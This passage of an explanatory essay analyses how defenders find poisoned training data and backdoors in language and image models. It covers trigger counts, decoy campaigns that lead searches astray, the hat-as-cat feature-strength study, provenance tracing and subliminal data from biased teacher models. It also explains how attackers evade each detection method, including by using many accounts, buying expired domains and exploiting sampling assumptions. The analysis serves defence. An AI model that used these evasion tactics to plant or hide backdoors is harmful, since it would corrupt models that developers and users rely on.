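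Using several triggers, however, requires more documents. An attacker who divides 250 documents among five triggers has 50 for each, and the gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested failed with 100. Giving each trigger the 250 documents that worked would take 1,250 in total. Varying only the text around a single trigger takes far fewer, but every document still contains the trigger, and a searcher with two or three verified poisons may notice it. Phantom data avoid this trade-off because they have no visible trigger, though they must make up a large share of the training set.

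The attacker also doesn't know which examples the defender will find. If each of five known poisons is equally likely to come from any of the five campaigns, they will cover 3.4 campaigns on average, and ten will cover about 4.5. The attacker can counter this by making one campaign crude enough to attract attention, so that the seed comes from that campaign and leads the search away from the others. None of the tests of SAGE or CodeTracer measured the effect of such a decoy.

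The seed may also be false, but Gao and colleagues did not test invented reports, so their results do not show how much damage one could do. There is better evidence about contamination among the verified clean examples. Han and colleagues cite a study in which five detectors that start from a trusted clean set all failed badly when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

The defender can reduce this risk by drawing the clean examples at random, because an attacker cannot predict which ones will be chosen. Low prevalence makes poison hard to find, but it also makes a random draw less likely to include any. If 1% of the corpus is poisoned, a draw of 20 has about an 18% chance of including a poisoned example. If 250 examples in a billion are poisoned, the chance is 1 in 200,000.

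### When a backdoor is just another feature

A more basic objection is that the data may not determine which examples are poisoned. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. The trained model then tended to classify anything wearing a hat as a cat. The altered pictures were plausible and correctly labeled. ImageNet also contains a backdoor that nobody planted, because adding a tennis ball to another picture can make a model classify it as "tennis ball".

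Two collections could be identical even though an attacker added the hats in one and the cats' owners happened to like hats in the other. Any detector that examines only the data must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Some defences assume that poisoned examples form a separate group inside the network. Others assume that the trigger is small or that the poison makes the model less accurate on ordinary images. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

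They propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A feature is anything an image either has or lacks, such as a hat. Its strength is

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

where g(k) is the model's average score for the given label on images with the feature, after training on k examples that have it. If 100 hat pictures give an average score of 0.40 and 101 give 0.41, the strength is 0.01. The assumption has a good rationale, since an attack works only if the trigger strongly affects the model. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the planted one.

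Khaddaj and colleagues estimated these strengths by training 100,000 models on random parts of CIFAR-10. They tested eight attacks, with 1.5% to 10% of the images poisoned, and in most cases deleted the 10% of images with the highest scores. Accuracy on images with the trigger, which had ranged from 11% to 76%, rose to between 83% and 85%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2 to 3 points. In one of the eight cases, the random halves contained so much poison that one more example made no difference, so the measured strength was zero. Using smaller parts solved the problem, but the researchers diagnosed it using their knowledge of which images were poisoned, which a defender would not have.

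A seed of verified poisons can supply part of the missing assumption, because it establishes something the data alone can't, that somebody planted these examples. Han and colleagues point out that a defence with only clean examples has to treat everything unusual as suspect, whereas known poisons show where to look. One poisoned cat picture is still ambiguous, because the trigger could be the hat, the sofa or the lighting. A second poisoned picture with a hat but no sofa narrows the choice, and so does a clean picture of a cat on a sofa.

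Even a searcher who is certain that the hat is the trigger cannot tell planted hats from natural ones by looking. If 60 of 100 pictures of cats in hats are planted, flagging all 100 gives full recall and 60% precision. This may be acceptable for cleaning a model, because the model would learn the same false rule from the other 40 pictures. But the seed contains no information about a second backdoor triggered by umbrellas.

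### Following the source

A searcher can use a known bad example's origin, as well as its content, to find the others. They can look up which account or website it came from, when it appeared and which model wrote it, then examine everything else with the same origin. This works even if the documents look entirely innocent.

Suppose an attacker posts 250 poisoned files from five accounts, along with 1,750 harmless ones to make the accounts look normal. In a corpus of a billion files, one file in 4 million is poisoned, but in those accounts one in eight is. One known poisoned file leads to an account with about 50 poisoned files and 350 harmless ones, few enough to read or simply delete. If all five accounts opened in the same week, searching by date may turn up the other four.

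For subliminal data, it is useful to record which model wrote the text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking this and testing that model for unwanted traits. Draganov and colleagues also recommend combining records of origin with audits of the dataset and the trained model. In Goodfire's OLMo study, the most effective change was to discard everything written by four of the source models.

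Attackers can respond by using more accounts, which takes time and money, or by exploiting someone else's reputation. A poisoned comment on a popular website has the same web address as the article above it, so deleting by address would discard the article too. An attacker who buys an expired domain inherits its history. Records of where text came from are also lost when people copy it from one site to another, and people who post a model's output rarely name the model.

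For estimating the total, a search by origin is a better second search than one using another embedding, because it fails for different reasons from a search by content. Searches by origin and by content are not fully independent, though, because a careless attacker may leave obvious traces in both the accounts and the text.

### Which guarantees survive an attacker?

An attacker can corrupt a recall estimate from PU learning in advance, but not one from random sampling. Suppose the attacker plants 50 crude poisons and 200 subtle ones, and a keyword filter finds ten of the crude ones. A PU method that assumes SCAR can then estimate the total at only 50, as in the example where every known fake review gushed about the service. A search that finds all 50 crude poisons will appear to have 100% recall, when the true figure is 20%.

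SCAR is an assumption about how the seed was found, and the attacker can influence that by deciding which poisons will be conspicuous. With random sampling, the defender decides how to choose examples after the attacker has finished, and every poison has the same chance of entering the sample, however the attacker wrote or arranged them. The chance that 14 randomly drawn poisons all come from the 50 crude ones is less than 0.2¹⁴, or about one in 6 billion. The bound that Lewis and colleagues use holds for every possible arrangement of the poisons. An attacker can still force the defender to review a very large sample by planting few documents.

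The guarantee holds only if the attacker cannot adapt the corpus to the sample. If the corpus consists of links, somebody could change the linked files after the defender draws the sample, so the defender needs to store the files or their fingerprints first. The random numbers must also be unpredictable, and nobody who could alter the corpus should see the sample.

Random sampling still needs a reviewer who can recognise the poison, so sampling single documents is of little use against phantom data. The defender could instead sample whole sources, fine-tune a model on each and question that model. If 100 of 10,000 sources come from a biased teacher, the defender would need about 1,400 fine-tuning runs on average to find the 14 bad sources required to certify 80% recall. The certificate would cover only traits that the questions can reveal. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, direct questions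 exposed the ordinary phantom attack every time but were much less reliable when the preference appeared only after a trigger.
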